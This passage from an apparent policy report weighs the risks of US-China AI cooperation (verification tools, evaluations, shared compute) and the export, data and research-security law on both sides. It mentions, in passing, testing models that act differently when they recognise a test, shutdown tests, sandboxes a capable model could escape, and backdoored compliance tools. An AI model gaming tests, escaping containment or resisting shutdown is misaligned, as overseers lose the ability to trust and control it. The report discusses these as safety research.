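| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification tools check a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute went into training it. They do well on the first two questions because they usually confirm something the owner already knows. The partners can also agree in advance what a tool will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could photograph one another's territory from the air only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The risks are greater if the partners have to explain their chips to each other, or if inspectors enter a data centre and see its security systems. A partner could also plant a backdoor in a tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall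 and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Verification tools are also more valuable when rivals build them together, because neither government would trust a compute meter that the other had built alone. The ratings don't include this advantage.

Protocols are written procedures, such as the steps a developer should take before releasing a model. They have the lowest ratings because the partners only write down what both already know and don't work on a model. The main danger is political, since governments and companies can use standards to favour themselves. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, for example, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors largely pushed through some international telecommunications standards themselves, then used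 these rules as cover to impose them on foreign companies in China. The researchers consider such misuse the exception.

A shared protocol for reporting incidents would be useful immediately. EconoTimes reported on 17 November 2026, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, that nobody had publicly explained who would staff the new US-China incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A small joint team could define a reportable incident and write a standard reporting form without either side revealing anything about its models.

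Infrastructure includes shared computers and shared software, which carry very different risks. A partner could use computers intended for safety research to train a harmful system, though partners sharing a machine can also watch each other, which makes secret misuse harder. General software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot, reveals little about any country's systems. The risks of shared computers are therefore not a reason to refuse a proposal for shared software.

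Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers often look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. These methods can be valuable outside testing too. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now include that in their models' standing instructions. A test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants to build that ability a score to aim for. Elicitation methods are therefore an exception to the earlier advice to share methods freely.

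Tests for false or biased answers avoid most of these problems. Some also need a foreign partner, because judging a model's answers in Chinese takes people who know the language and culture.

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the benefits of cooperation in each area and that their lists of risks and areas are incomplete. They also warn against reading a higher rating as a reason to avoid an area. The ratings are judgements by 22 people, none of whom was listed at a Chinese institution. A reviewer in Beijing might worry much more than they would about a verification tool that worked only on American chips.

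### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union, while each had weapons aimed at the other. Both governments benefited from making an accidental war less likely, and Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

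The four questions help explain why this worked. The lock made Soviet weapons safer without making them more powerful. This benefited both the Soviet Union and everyone within range of those weapons. The Americans had to explain only the lock. Because Soviet engineers could build their own version, neither side had to let the other near its weapons.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this kind of assistance in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), and his explanation centres on how complex the safety technology is. An engineer who understands the idea of a simple lock can usually build one. A complex safety system also depends on know-how that people learn by working together. Passing it on takes long, close contact, during which either side may reveal something about its weapons. Engineers later built American locks deep into the warhead's electronics, so explaining the lock fully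 would have meant explaining part of the warhead.

Close contact also needs political permission, which governments can withdraw. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. By 2026, strategic competition had derailed their official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Such meetings keep people in touch, but they can't easily replace official work. By contrast, a lock that Soviet engineers had built for themselves would have kept working whatever happened to relations with Washington.

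A description of a test for whether an AI model obeys a shutdown command is similar to the early locks, while a security module inside a chip is more like the later ones. The comparison is imperfect because a very simple idea can be powerful in AI. Adding the four words "think step by step" to a prompt makes models better at many tasks, including harmful ones. The early locks were safe to share because they were both simple and useless for building a stronger bomb, so an AI proposal should be both simple and useless for building a more capable model.

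### Where American and Chinese documents agree

A project can pass all four questions and still fail because the partners care about different problems. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns by comparing 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages, including regulations, technical standards and company reports. They went through the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the AI risk or governance method each concerned. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and resolved any differences through discussion.

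"Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that the countries mostly differed.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; simulated attacks |
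| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or compute; legal liability; trial schemes |

Despite the moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities, the partners would have to agree on what a joint test should measure before they wrote any test items. American officials asked how much an AI system would help people develop a weapon beyond what they could already find on the internet. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute, tested models on hazardous chemicals but at first classed the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a chemical and still do badly on the American one because it helped with steps that looked innocent.

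Siddiqui and colleagues recommend dividing the topics among several forums. Governments would discuss how to test AI for abilities that threaten national security and how to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups. Standards bodies would work on the reliability and robustness of commercial products, leaving national security out. Chinese companies could join, or work alongside, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops ways to trace where images and other media came from. In unofficial talks, experts could explore newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of compute. This division seems sensible because standards engineers could finish their work even if the security talks broke down.

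The comparison is somewhat out of date. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on a Biden executive order that has since been rescinded. The executive branch produced 161 of the 189 American passages. The researchers expect American interest in international standards to survive the change of government, but they can't say the same of every topic in the table.

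Sharing a concern also does not necessarily make joint work on it safe. Both countries want to prevent the theft of model weights, but a laboratory that explained exactly how it guards its weights would be telling a rival how to steal them. The partners could instead write a general security standard and keep their own arrangements secret.

### Civilian fields and the topics of autumn 2026

Other proposals focus on useful applications rather than safety research. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding used ChatGPT to help analyse 714 documents that four international organisations published between 2016 and March 2024. They identified five fields in which the organisations' aims fit together: the environment, healthcare, education, farming and cybersecurity. But 508 of the documents came from the OECD and NATO, and China belongs to neither, so the study is better evidence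 of what Western governments would welcome than of what the Chinese government wants.

Chinese writers have proposed similar lists, though. Sun Chenghao, writing in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests pilot projects in climate monitoring, disaster management, farming, basic education and early warning of epidemics. Yicai Global's opinion piece *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) proposes a list of "red lines" for competition and a list of areas for cooperation. The first would put military AI, attacks on critical infrastructure and advanced chip design off limits. The second would include extreme-weather forecasting, clean energy, energy storage materials, basic mathematics and astronomy.

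Some of these fields are safer than others. Climate and astronomy have plenty of public data, and a model that predicts rainfall can do little else. Farming is similar as long as the partners use published crop and satellite data. Health is harder because useful models often need patient records, and privacy is the one risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak agreement. Partners could start with published hospital statistics, or each could train a model on its own patients' records and compare the results. Biological research needs particular care because a model that helps design medicines may also help design toxins.

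In education, it would be much easier to agree on a mathematics tutor than a history tutor. But joint research on mathematics itself is riskier than it looks, because a method that makes a model better at proving theorems may also make it better at reasoning in general. Turobov and colleagues list cybersecurity because everyone faces the same threats, but it also comes close to one of Yicai's red lines. Most governments would accept shared advice on fixing known flaws, but very few would accept shared research on finding new ones.

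American specialists discussed a narrower set of topics at the Brookings Institution in Washington on 6 October. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and building sandboxes (closed environments for running a model) that a capable model can't escape. Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing" about incidents, starting with limited and even public information. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought standards and guidelines were more realistic than arms control.

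All the speakers China Daily named worked at American institutions, so this was more a discussion about China than with it. Still, Xiao and colleagues had raised some of the same subjects in June. The Tsinghua centre behind their collection has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings since 2019, and its deputy director, Xiao Qian, recommends joint discussions on evaluation and better communication about major incidents. Yicai also published a piece in favour of both on 2 November. Specialists on both sides therefore support testing and incident reporting, but the two governments have committed only to incident reporting.

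### Three proposals worked through

The next table applies the four questions to a weather model, a compute meter and a test of cyberattack ability, each in a wide and a narrow version. The ratings are illustrative and use the scale from Bucknall and colleagues, with "high" added. They shouldn't be averaged, because one high rating is enough reason to refuse a project. A low risk of tampering, for example, doesn't make up for a high risk of leaking secrets.

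| Proposal | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model, public data only | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Weather model with unpublished readings from military sites | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | High | Moderate |
| Compute meter inside the newest chips | Minimal | Moderate | High | Moderate |
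| Compute meter as open software on older chips | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Cyberattack test with secret flaws and the best models | Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Cyberattack test with old flaws and open-weight models | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Minimal |

#### A weather model trained on public data

Huawei and Google DeepMind each published an AI weather model in 2023, both trained on the same European archive of past weather. Either side would therefore gain little from a joint weather model that it couldn't obtain alone. Armed forces already use weather forecasts. The partners could fairly easily notice tampering in everyday forecasts by comparing each one with the weather that followed. A fault that affected only rare storms could stay hidden for longer, so each side should keep its own copy of the model and test it on past disasters.

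The answer changes if someone proposes to improve the model with unpublished readings from military airfields or coastal radar, because those readings could reveal where the instruments are and how well they work. The partners could get much of the benefit by adding only readings that each government is willing to publish.

#### A tool that measures training compute

A developer can estimate the compute in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved, and the length of the run. For example, 1,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for ten days, perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations. If a tool reports all of these figures, the rival learns how well the developer's engineers keep their chips busy. Even with only the total, anyone who knows how good the finished model is can estimate how efficient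 the training method was.

Most of that information stays private if the tool reports only whether the run stayed below an agreed limit, such as 10²⁴ operations. The other large risk comes from building the meter into the newest chips, because the designers would have to explain those chips to the partner. The project becomes acceptable if the meter is open software running on a small cluster of older chips. Someone could still hide a backdoor in the code, so the project's last rating stays a little above minimal.

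The narrow version produces a prototype on old chips, which won't show whether a determined government could cheat on new ones. But partners could still learn which measurements they both trust before deciding whether to go further.

#### A test of cyberattack ability

The most informative version of this test would use software flaws unknown outside the project. The partners would run it on both sides' best models, with the safeguards off and with every elicitation method they had. Both governments should refuse this version, because each side would learn about undisclosed flaws it could exploit and ways to make its own models better at attacking.

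A narrower version could test only open-weight models, using flaws that companies had fixed years ago. The partners would publish the test items and agree on how to report results, including how many attempts the model had and how much the run cost. Ordinary prompts would be enough, so nobody would need to share an elicitation method.

Using old flaws makes the test safer but less accurate, because a model may have read about them during training, and a high score could then reflect memory more than skill. The partners could reduce this problem by inventing small practice networks that resemble no real system. They would mainly gain a common way of measuring, which each government could then apply in private to its own models, using its own secret test items.

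### When safety research makes models more capable

The first of the four questions is the hardest to answer, because nobody knows the result of research in advance. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made the systems far more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger.

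A careful reviewer of an early proposal for that research would probably have rated its effect on capabilities as minimal. Reviewers could misjudge a joint project today in the same way. If the project produced an unexpected result, the partners could agree to stop, but both would already know the result.

Another useful question is whether a developer who cared nothing about safety would want to use the work if it succeeded. Such a developer would clearly want to use human feedback, but would have little use for a shutdown test and none for a compute meter or a definition of an incident. Joint work on tests is generally safer than joint work on training methods, because a test measures a model without changing it. The distinction isn't perfect. Elicitation begins as part of testing, and research into how a model works internally could lead to better safeguards or to a better model.

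Another response is to publish the results, so that neither partner gains a private advantage. But a dangerous ability could still spread to everyone, and the partners may not benefit equally. A method that works best with a lot of compute will help American companies more than Chinese ones, while a method that lets developers use fewer chips will do more for China, which is short of them.

Refusing all joint work that might improve a model would go too far, however, because a system that follows instructions and rarely fails is both safer and easier to sell. Siddiqui and colleagues found strong agreement between the two countries on the need for reliable systems. Safety is hardest to separate from commercial value in work on reliability, so partners should expect it to improve both sides' products. Bucknall and colleagues note that the effect on dangerous capabilities can be a reason to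 avoid some research altogether, even without a partner. A government can accept commercial gains on both sides and still refuse joint work on elicitation, because the partner could use the same methods to draw out a model's ability to attack computer networks.

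## Screening partners and meeting the law on both sides

A project that passes the four questions can still be unsafe with the wrong partner. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, says in its report *AI entanglements* that the same computer vision methods can help doctors find cancer cells and help police pick out members of an ethnic group. A government or university therefore has to examine the partner as well as the topic, and it should do so before applying for permits, because the permits it needs depend on the partner.

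### Checking a partner

A reviewer can work through five checks in order:

1. Who is the partner? The reviewer needs its legal name in Chinese, since several institutions can have almost the same name in English, and the name of the laboratory that will do the work. One university may contain both a children's hospital and a missile laboratory.
2. Who funds and controls it? Scientific papers usually name the grants behind them. With a company, the reviewer should follow the chain of owners to the top, because several American rules depend on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters.
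3. Does it work for the armed forces or the police? Governments publish lists of some such institutions. Other signs are joint laboratories with a security ministry and courses for military students.
4. What could someone do with the result? This includes uses the partners don't intend, and the other research of the scientists involved.
5. Which permissions does each side need? Both governments may require some, and so may the funder.

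Military ties are the hardest to judge. The Seven Sons of National Defence, nominally civilian universities under China's industry ministry, are a major source of research and staff for its defence industry, and refusing them is easy to justify for most AI work. Tsinghua University is a harder case because it does important military AI research but is also one of China's leading centres for civilian AI. It also hosts the centre that holds unofficial talks with Brookings. MERICS left Tsinghua out of its own risk assessment. A reviewer in Beijing who refused every university with military work would have to refuse the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which runs a laboratory for the Pentagon. In such cases it makes more sense to judge the particular laboratory and name the project's staff in the contract.

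Partners also change over time. In 1997 French and Chinese institutes founded a joint laboratory called LIAMA, partly to encourage Chinese computer scientists to publish internationally. The Chinese founder, the Institute of Automation, now has extensive partnerships with public security agencies, and some of these partnerships have led to commercial mass surveillance technology. MERICS doubts that joint biometric recognition projects there would get official approval today. A multi-year project should repeat the checks annually and whenever a partner gets a new owner or a large new funder.

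### How often European researchers work with military partners

For its study, published in late 2023, MERICS collected 36,951 English-language papers on AI from 2017 to 2022, each with at least one author at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong and at least one in the EU, Norway, Switzerland or the UK. Of these, 16,386 had Chinese co-authors from institutions that the military controlled or had close ties to. MERICS calls this "roughly half", although it is 44%.

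The 44% figure describes the institutions behind the papers, not whether the papers had military uses. MERICS found many papers from such universities on medicine and the environment. To find the riskier work, it searched for keywords connected with biometric surveillance, cybersecurity, information operations and other military uses, and compared the results with a list of Chinese institutions that posed higher risks in those areas. Some of the collaborations were clearly problematic. But a keyword search can miss a paper that treats a military problem as pure mathematics, and it can flag harmless work.

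Funding was easier to trace. About half the papers disclosed a funder, and 80% of those had Chinese funding. Seven papers acknowledged money from China's National Defense Basic Scientific Research Program, so a European co-author could have spotted the connection there. The German foreign ministry paid for the study, and China had sanctioned MERICS in 2021, so Chinese readers may distrust its choice of risky institutions. However, anyone can look up the papers.

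In September 2025, the US House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that combined Pentagon funding with Chinese co-authors. It linked more than half of them to China's defence research and industry. The papers cover every field of science, and the committee was campaigning for tighter rules. Still, the share is close to the European one, which suggests that such partnerships remained common after MERICS's data ended.

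### When checks fail

In 2022 a researcher at the Bundeswehr University Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, published a study with colleagues at the Information Engineering University of the People's Liberation Army. The Chinese university was part of the force responsible for cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. The researchers used machine learning to extract data from remote sensing images, which automated targeting systems also need to do. MERICS doesn't show that the Chinese military used the result, but the partner's name alone should have prompted questions.

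A partner's name may also not reveal its ties to the police. In 2021 a researcher at the University of Huddersfield and colleagues at the Xi'an University of Posts and Telecommunications proposed a neural network for detecting "abnormalities" in people's behaviour on surveillance video. The Xi'an university runs joint laboratories with China's Ministry of Public Security. A reviewer would have had to look into the university's police ties and the purpose of the research to identify the risk.

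Security advice has worked in other cases. It led a European speech recognition researcher to turn down iFLYTEK, a Chinese company that had developed monitoring tools for the police. It also led a mathematician working on target recognition to drop plans to invite a Chinese researcher who worked on killer drones.

But screening can also stop harmless work. In May 2019, soon after Washington put Huawei on its trade blacklist, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a New York-based publisher of technical journals, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. The reviewers would only have read manuscripts already submitted for publication. The institute lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. It had probably read them too broadly because it feared penalties, and a university with no export lawyer could easily do the same. A quick way to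 get an official answer would prevent many of these mistakes.

### American law

#### The science agreement

The United States and China signed their Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement in January 1979. About 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements accompany it, in fields from farming to nuclear fusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The agreement lapsed in August 2024. That December the two governments signed a protocol that extended it for five years, limited it to basic research, and added provisions on researchers' safety, transparency and data reciprocity. The protocol explicitly excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, 2024), and the US government's list of these technologies includes AI.

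American agencies therefore can't use the agreement to build AI systems with Chinese ministries. But the agreement covers work between governments, so leaving AI out doesn't stop a professor in Ohio from writing an AI paper with a colleague in Wuhan. It is less clear whether agencies can use it for joint theoretical work. A study of why neural networks learn would be basic research, but officials could see it as a contribution to an excluded technology.

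#### Sharing knowledge with foreign nationals

Under American export rules, showing controlled source code or technical know-how to a Chinese citizen in Boston counts as an export to China, unless that person is a permanent resident of the United States. The most useful exception for universities is for fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A project can lose this exception if its contract lets a sponsor veto publication. The exception also covers only what the research produces, so a company that brings confidential chip designs to the project may still need a licence to show them to foreign colleagues.

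Access to American models can change suddenly too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (PBS News, 2026). The restrictions later ended, but a joint team that depended on either model would have had to stop work or split its staff by nationality.

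The Entity List, the blacklist that included Huawei, names foreign organisations that can't receive American-controlled goods, software or know-how without a licence. It includes many of China's defence universities. In September 2025 Washington extended it to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended the extension for a year that November as part of a trade truce. A project's lawyers should check whether the extension applies again and plan for new listings. In June 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an American interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

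#### Chips and rented computing power

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China but grants some licences. Conditions published in January 2026 included independent testing of every shipment and checks on the buyer's customers (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants also had to list any remote users in China or with a Chinese parent company. A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by moving an office abroad. Guidance from 31 May confirmed that the requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026).

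Renting chips used to be much less restricted. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 considerably narrowed that guidance. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent the use of data centres in third countries to get round the chip restrictions.

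Suppliers now need a licence to export advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together, and that the requirement also applies if the use changes after the sale. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

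A chip's total processing performance is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That is plenty for most medical or climate research but far too little for a frontier model. Even a small project may have trouble, though, because the limit seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the provider also has to investigate its customers' direct and indirect owners. It might decide that a university group isn't worth the effort.

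The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying users headquartered in the United States. This makes Brazil, which belongs to both GPAI and WAICO, less convenient as a neutral place for shared computers. However, BIS formally removed a control on AI model weights that it had already decided not to enforce. Weights no longer have their own licence category, although sending them to an organisation on the Entity List could still break the law.

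China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures a day after the United States announced its data-center chip rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so a university that wants an exception for joint safety research can still request one.

#### Research funding, data and DeepSeek

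American research-security law mostly works by attaching conditions to federal funding. Federal agencies require applicants to disclose their foreign appointments and funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people on federal research grants from "malign" foreign talent programmes, which typically pay scientists to transfer knowledge or hide their foreign ties. It still allows ordinary conferences and joint publications. Scientists may lose a grant for concealing a Chinese partnership that might have been legal if they had disclosed it.

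Since April 2025 Justice Department rules have also barred or restricted many transactions that would give Chinese parties access to large sets of Americans' personal data. The threshold is 10,000 people for health data and 100 for genomes, and the rules apply even if patients' names are removed. They exempt federally funded research.

In late July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. It made the order public in October. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. The order doesn't stop universities or private companies from using DeepSeek's open models, but if a joint team built a diagnostic tool on one of them, federal veterans' hospitals couldn't buy it. The department cited DeepSeek's servers in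 China and Chinese authorities' possible access to American data. China's commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and accused Washington of using national security as a cover for suppressing Chinese companies, according to *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (Global Times, 2026).

### European, British and Canadian rules

Chinese institutions can join many projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, but they usually have to pay their own costs. They can't take part in any capacity in its "innovation actions", which turn research into prototypes and products. Individual calls for proposals may also exclude them from other work. A Chinese university might therefore be able to join a study of how to detect crop disease but not a project to build the detector.

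EU export controls exempt basic research, and those relevant to AI mostly cover hardware, so universities have to judge many projects for themselves. One university compliance officer told MERICS that scientists at the university routinely did "clearly dual-use" AI research with Chinese partners linked to the military or security services, and that most of it wasn't basic research. A national authority had recently ordered a project with a Chinese defence university to stop, although the software wasn't on the control list. Continuing a project can therefore be unlawful even if it isn't on any list. The EU's 2024 recommendation on research security asks governments and universities to improve their checks, but it isn't binding.

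Personal data has much stricter protection. European law treats health records as especially sensitive, and sending them to China requires a legal basis and safeguards against access by the state. Opening a file remotely from China counts as a transfer. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data without adequate protection.

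Britain screens people and deals as well as projects. Chinese nationals need an Academic Technology Approval Scheme certificate before they can do postgraduate study or research in certain sensitive subjects, including AI. Ministers can also block technology transfers. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a Beijing company because the technology had possible military uses.

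Canada's policy is more mechanical and relies on two lists. One names about 100 research organisations with military or security links, most of them in China, and the other covers sensitive fields, including AI. Federal funders refuse a grant to advance one of these fields if anyone working on the project is affiliated with a listed organisation or receives funding from one. Applicants can predict the result, but a fixed list will miss a new military laboratory and may exclude a harmless group at a listed university. Britain's case-by-case system can distinguish between the two, but applicants wait longer.

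### Chinese law

#### Data

Chinese institutions need a legal route to send personal data abroad. Under rules from March 2024, an institution that exports sensitive data on more than 10,000 people in a year needs a security assessment by the national internet regulator. Below that number, it can generally use a standard contract or a certification. Health records count as sensitive data. "Important data", which covers information bearing on national security or the economy, requires an assessment whatever the quantity. Data from academic cooperation is exempt if it contains neither personal information nor important data, so sharing data is much easier in weather research and astronomy than in medicine. Genetic data has separate, stricter rules.

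#### Technology

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Until the final list takes effect, their Notice No. 48 requires Chinese institutions to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there. This requirement also covers transfers that had already begun. On the registration form, the institution must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

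The draft's tests for large models include using at least 10²⁶ operations in training, having 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that become a model's weights) or ranking in the world's top ten in certain assessments, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Nobody had specified which assessments would count. China would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure.

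China's proposed list of banned exports includes AI-driven malicious code generation, and its restricted list includes AI-assisted searching for software flaws. A joint cyberattack test that used newly discovered flaws could therefore break Chinese law as well as alarm US officials.

The draft would place fairly light limits on research. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that open-source releases, work on international standards and joint research using foreign resources would qualify for automatic licences, approved more or less on filing. Anything already public through open-source release or academic papers would need no licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) noted that foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests without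 receiving the model's weights. But running such a model on a foreign partner's own computers would count as an export.

WAICO's members would get extra help with exports needed for training, technology sharing and joint rules. A university in Malaysia, a member, might therefore face less paperwork than one in Canada. In its answers on ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site, the ministry says the controls aren't directed at any country and don't cover products made with the listed technologies. Public comment closed on 15 November, and the final terms could still differ from the draft.

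#### People and companies

The registration duty also applies when a foreign party gains ownership or effective control of the business that holds a listed technology. A joint venture could trigger the duty even if nobody sends a file abroad. Moving a company out of China may not put it beyond China's export rules. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had relocated to Singapore, complied with those rules.

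Staff may find it hard to travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Because this advice was not a published law, a foreign partner can't look up whom it covers. A project that depends on long visits should ask each researcher's employer in advance whether they can travel, and be able to continue by video.

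### A medical model in practice

Suppose a European university and a Chinese university want to train a model that finds lung disease in chest X-rays. They have scans from 30,000 European and 12,000 Chinese patients, which they plan to pool in an American company's European data centre. They would train the model there on 64 H100s for ten days. If the chips run at 40% of full speed, training would take about 2.2 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/4,500 of China's proposed threshold of 10²⁶.

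The main problem with the original plan is the patients' records. The project would need a security assessment in China because it includes 12,000 Chinese patients, and if Chinese researchers opened the European scans, that would count as a data transfer under EU law.

The partners could avoid moving the scans by using federated learning. The European university would send the same starting model to a computer at each university. Each computer would train it on local scans and return only the changes to the weights. The European university would combine both sets of changes, send out the updated model and repeat the process until the model stopped improving.

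This still carries some risk, because changes to the weights can reveal details of the records used in training. When many hospitals take part, encryption can hide each one's changes by revealing only the total, but with only two partners, either can subtract its own changes from the total and see the other's. The universities could add random noise to the changes, which protects patients but makes the model somewhat less accurate. They should also ask both data regulators to confirm that they don't regard the protected changes as personal data.

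Using the cloud would be simpler. If the Chinese university used all 64 chips directly, it would take up only about 8% of the new American limit. But the provider would have to count that use in its total for Chinese customers, and a public university shouldn't assume that a rule about "companies" exempts it. Chinese law is also uncertain. EconoTimes reported that researchers at Chinese laboratories have asked whether the new controls cover training on foreign-owned servers. In the federated version, the European university rents American chips only for its own scans, and the Chinese university uses its own computers.

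| Step | Main legal problem | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a Chinese partner | Entity List; military or police ties | Use an unlisted medical school and name its laboratory and staff in the contract |
| Pay for the work | Horizon Europe's limits on Chinese participation | Choose a research call open to China, with each side paying its own costs |
| Pool the scans | Chinese and EU privacy law | Leave the scans where they are and exchange protected changes to the weights |
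| Rent American chips | The November 2026 rule on remote access | Let only the European university use the cloud |
| Share the method and the model | Export controls on both sides | Leave out confidential company know-how, check both control lists and publish the results |
| Use the model on patients | Medical device and AI rules in each market | Treat clinical use as a separate project with its own approvals |

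Adding American patients' records would bring the project under the Justice Department's data rules, so the partners would again do better to leave those records in the United States. Before publishing the finished model, they should test whether anyone could extract a patient's details from it.

### What is possible without changing the law

As of December 2026, most small joint projects are lawful if the partners choose one another carefully and publish their work. Larger projects usually need a licence, and only a few are impossible without new rules.

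| Form of cooperation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Co-written papers and open software with unlisted institutions | Lawful, subject to funders' rules |
| Published tests of open-weight models | Lawful if they avoid controlled cyber or weapons information |
| Models trained separately on private data | Usually lawful with privacy safeguards |
| Giving a foreign partner a restricted Chinese model | Registration now; probably a licence under the draft |
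| Supplying new chips for more than the November limit of remote use by Chinese companies | American licence required |
| A Chinese partner in an EU innovation action | The EU would have to change its programme rules |
| Joint AI development under the US-China science agreement | The two governments would have to amend the 2024 protocol |

A joint frontier laboratory would need American licences for a very large number of chips, and probably Chinese permission to export the resulting model. Governments could allow joint safety testing with much smaller changes. For example, the United States and China could amend the protocol to permit joint tests on open-weight models while still excluding the development of new models.

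On the American side this would also involve Congress, because the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy manages the agreement. Since 2011, annual spending laws have barred that office and NASA from working bilaterally with China. The exceptions are work that Congress specifically authorises and work that the agency certifies, after consulting the FBI, as carrying no risk of transferring sensitive technology or data. A test that used only public models and published questions would have a good chance of qualifying for certification.

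## Starting with shared research, open models and joint testing

Joint tests on public models would be a modest addition to work that is already common. Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the ten years to early 2025, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Ellis (2025) reports in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* that China is also the strongest AI research partner of the UK and the EU. It is less clear whether this work is growing or shrinking.

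### How much the two sides publish together

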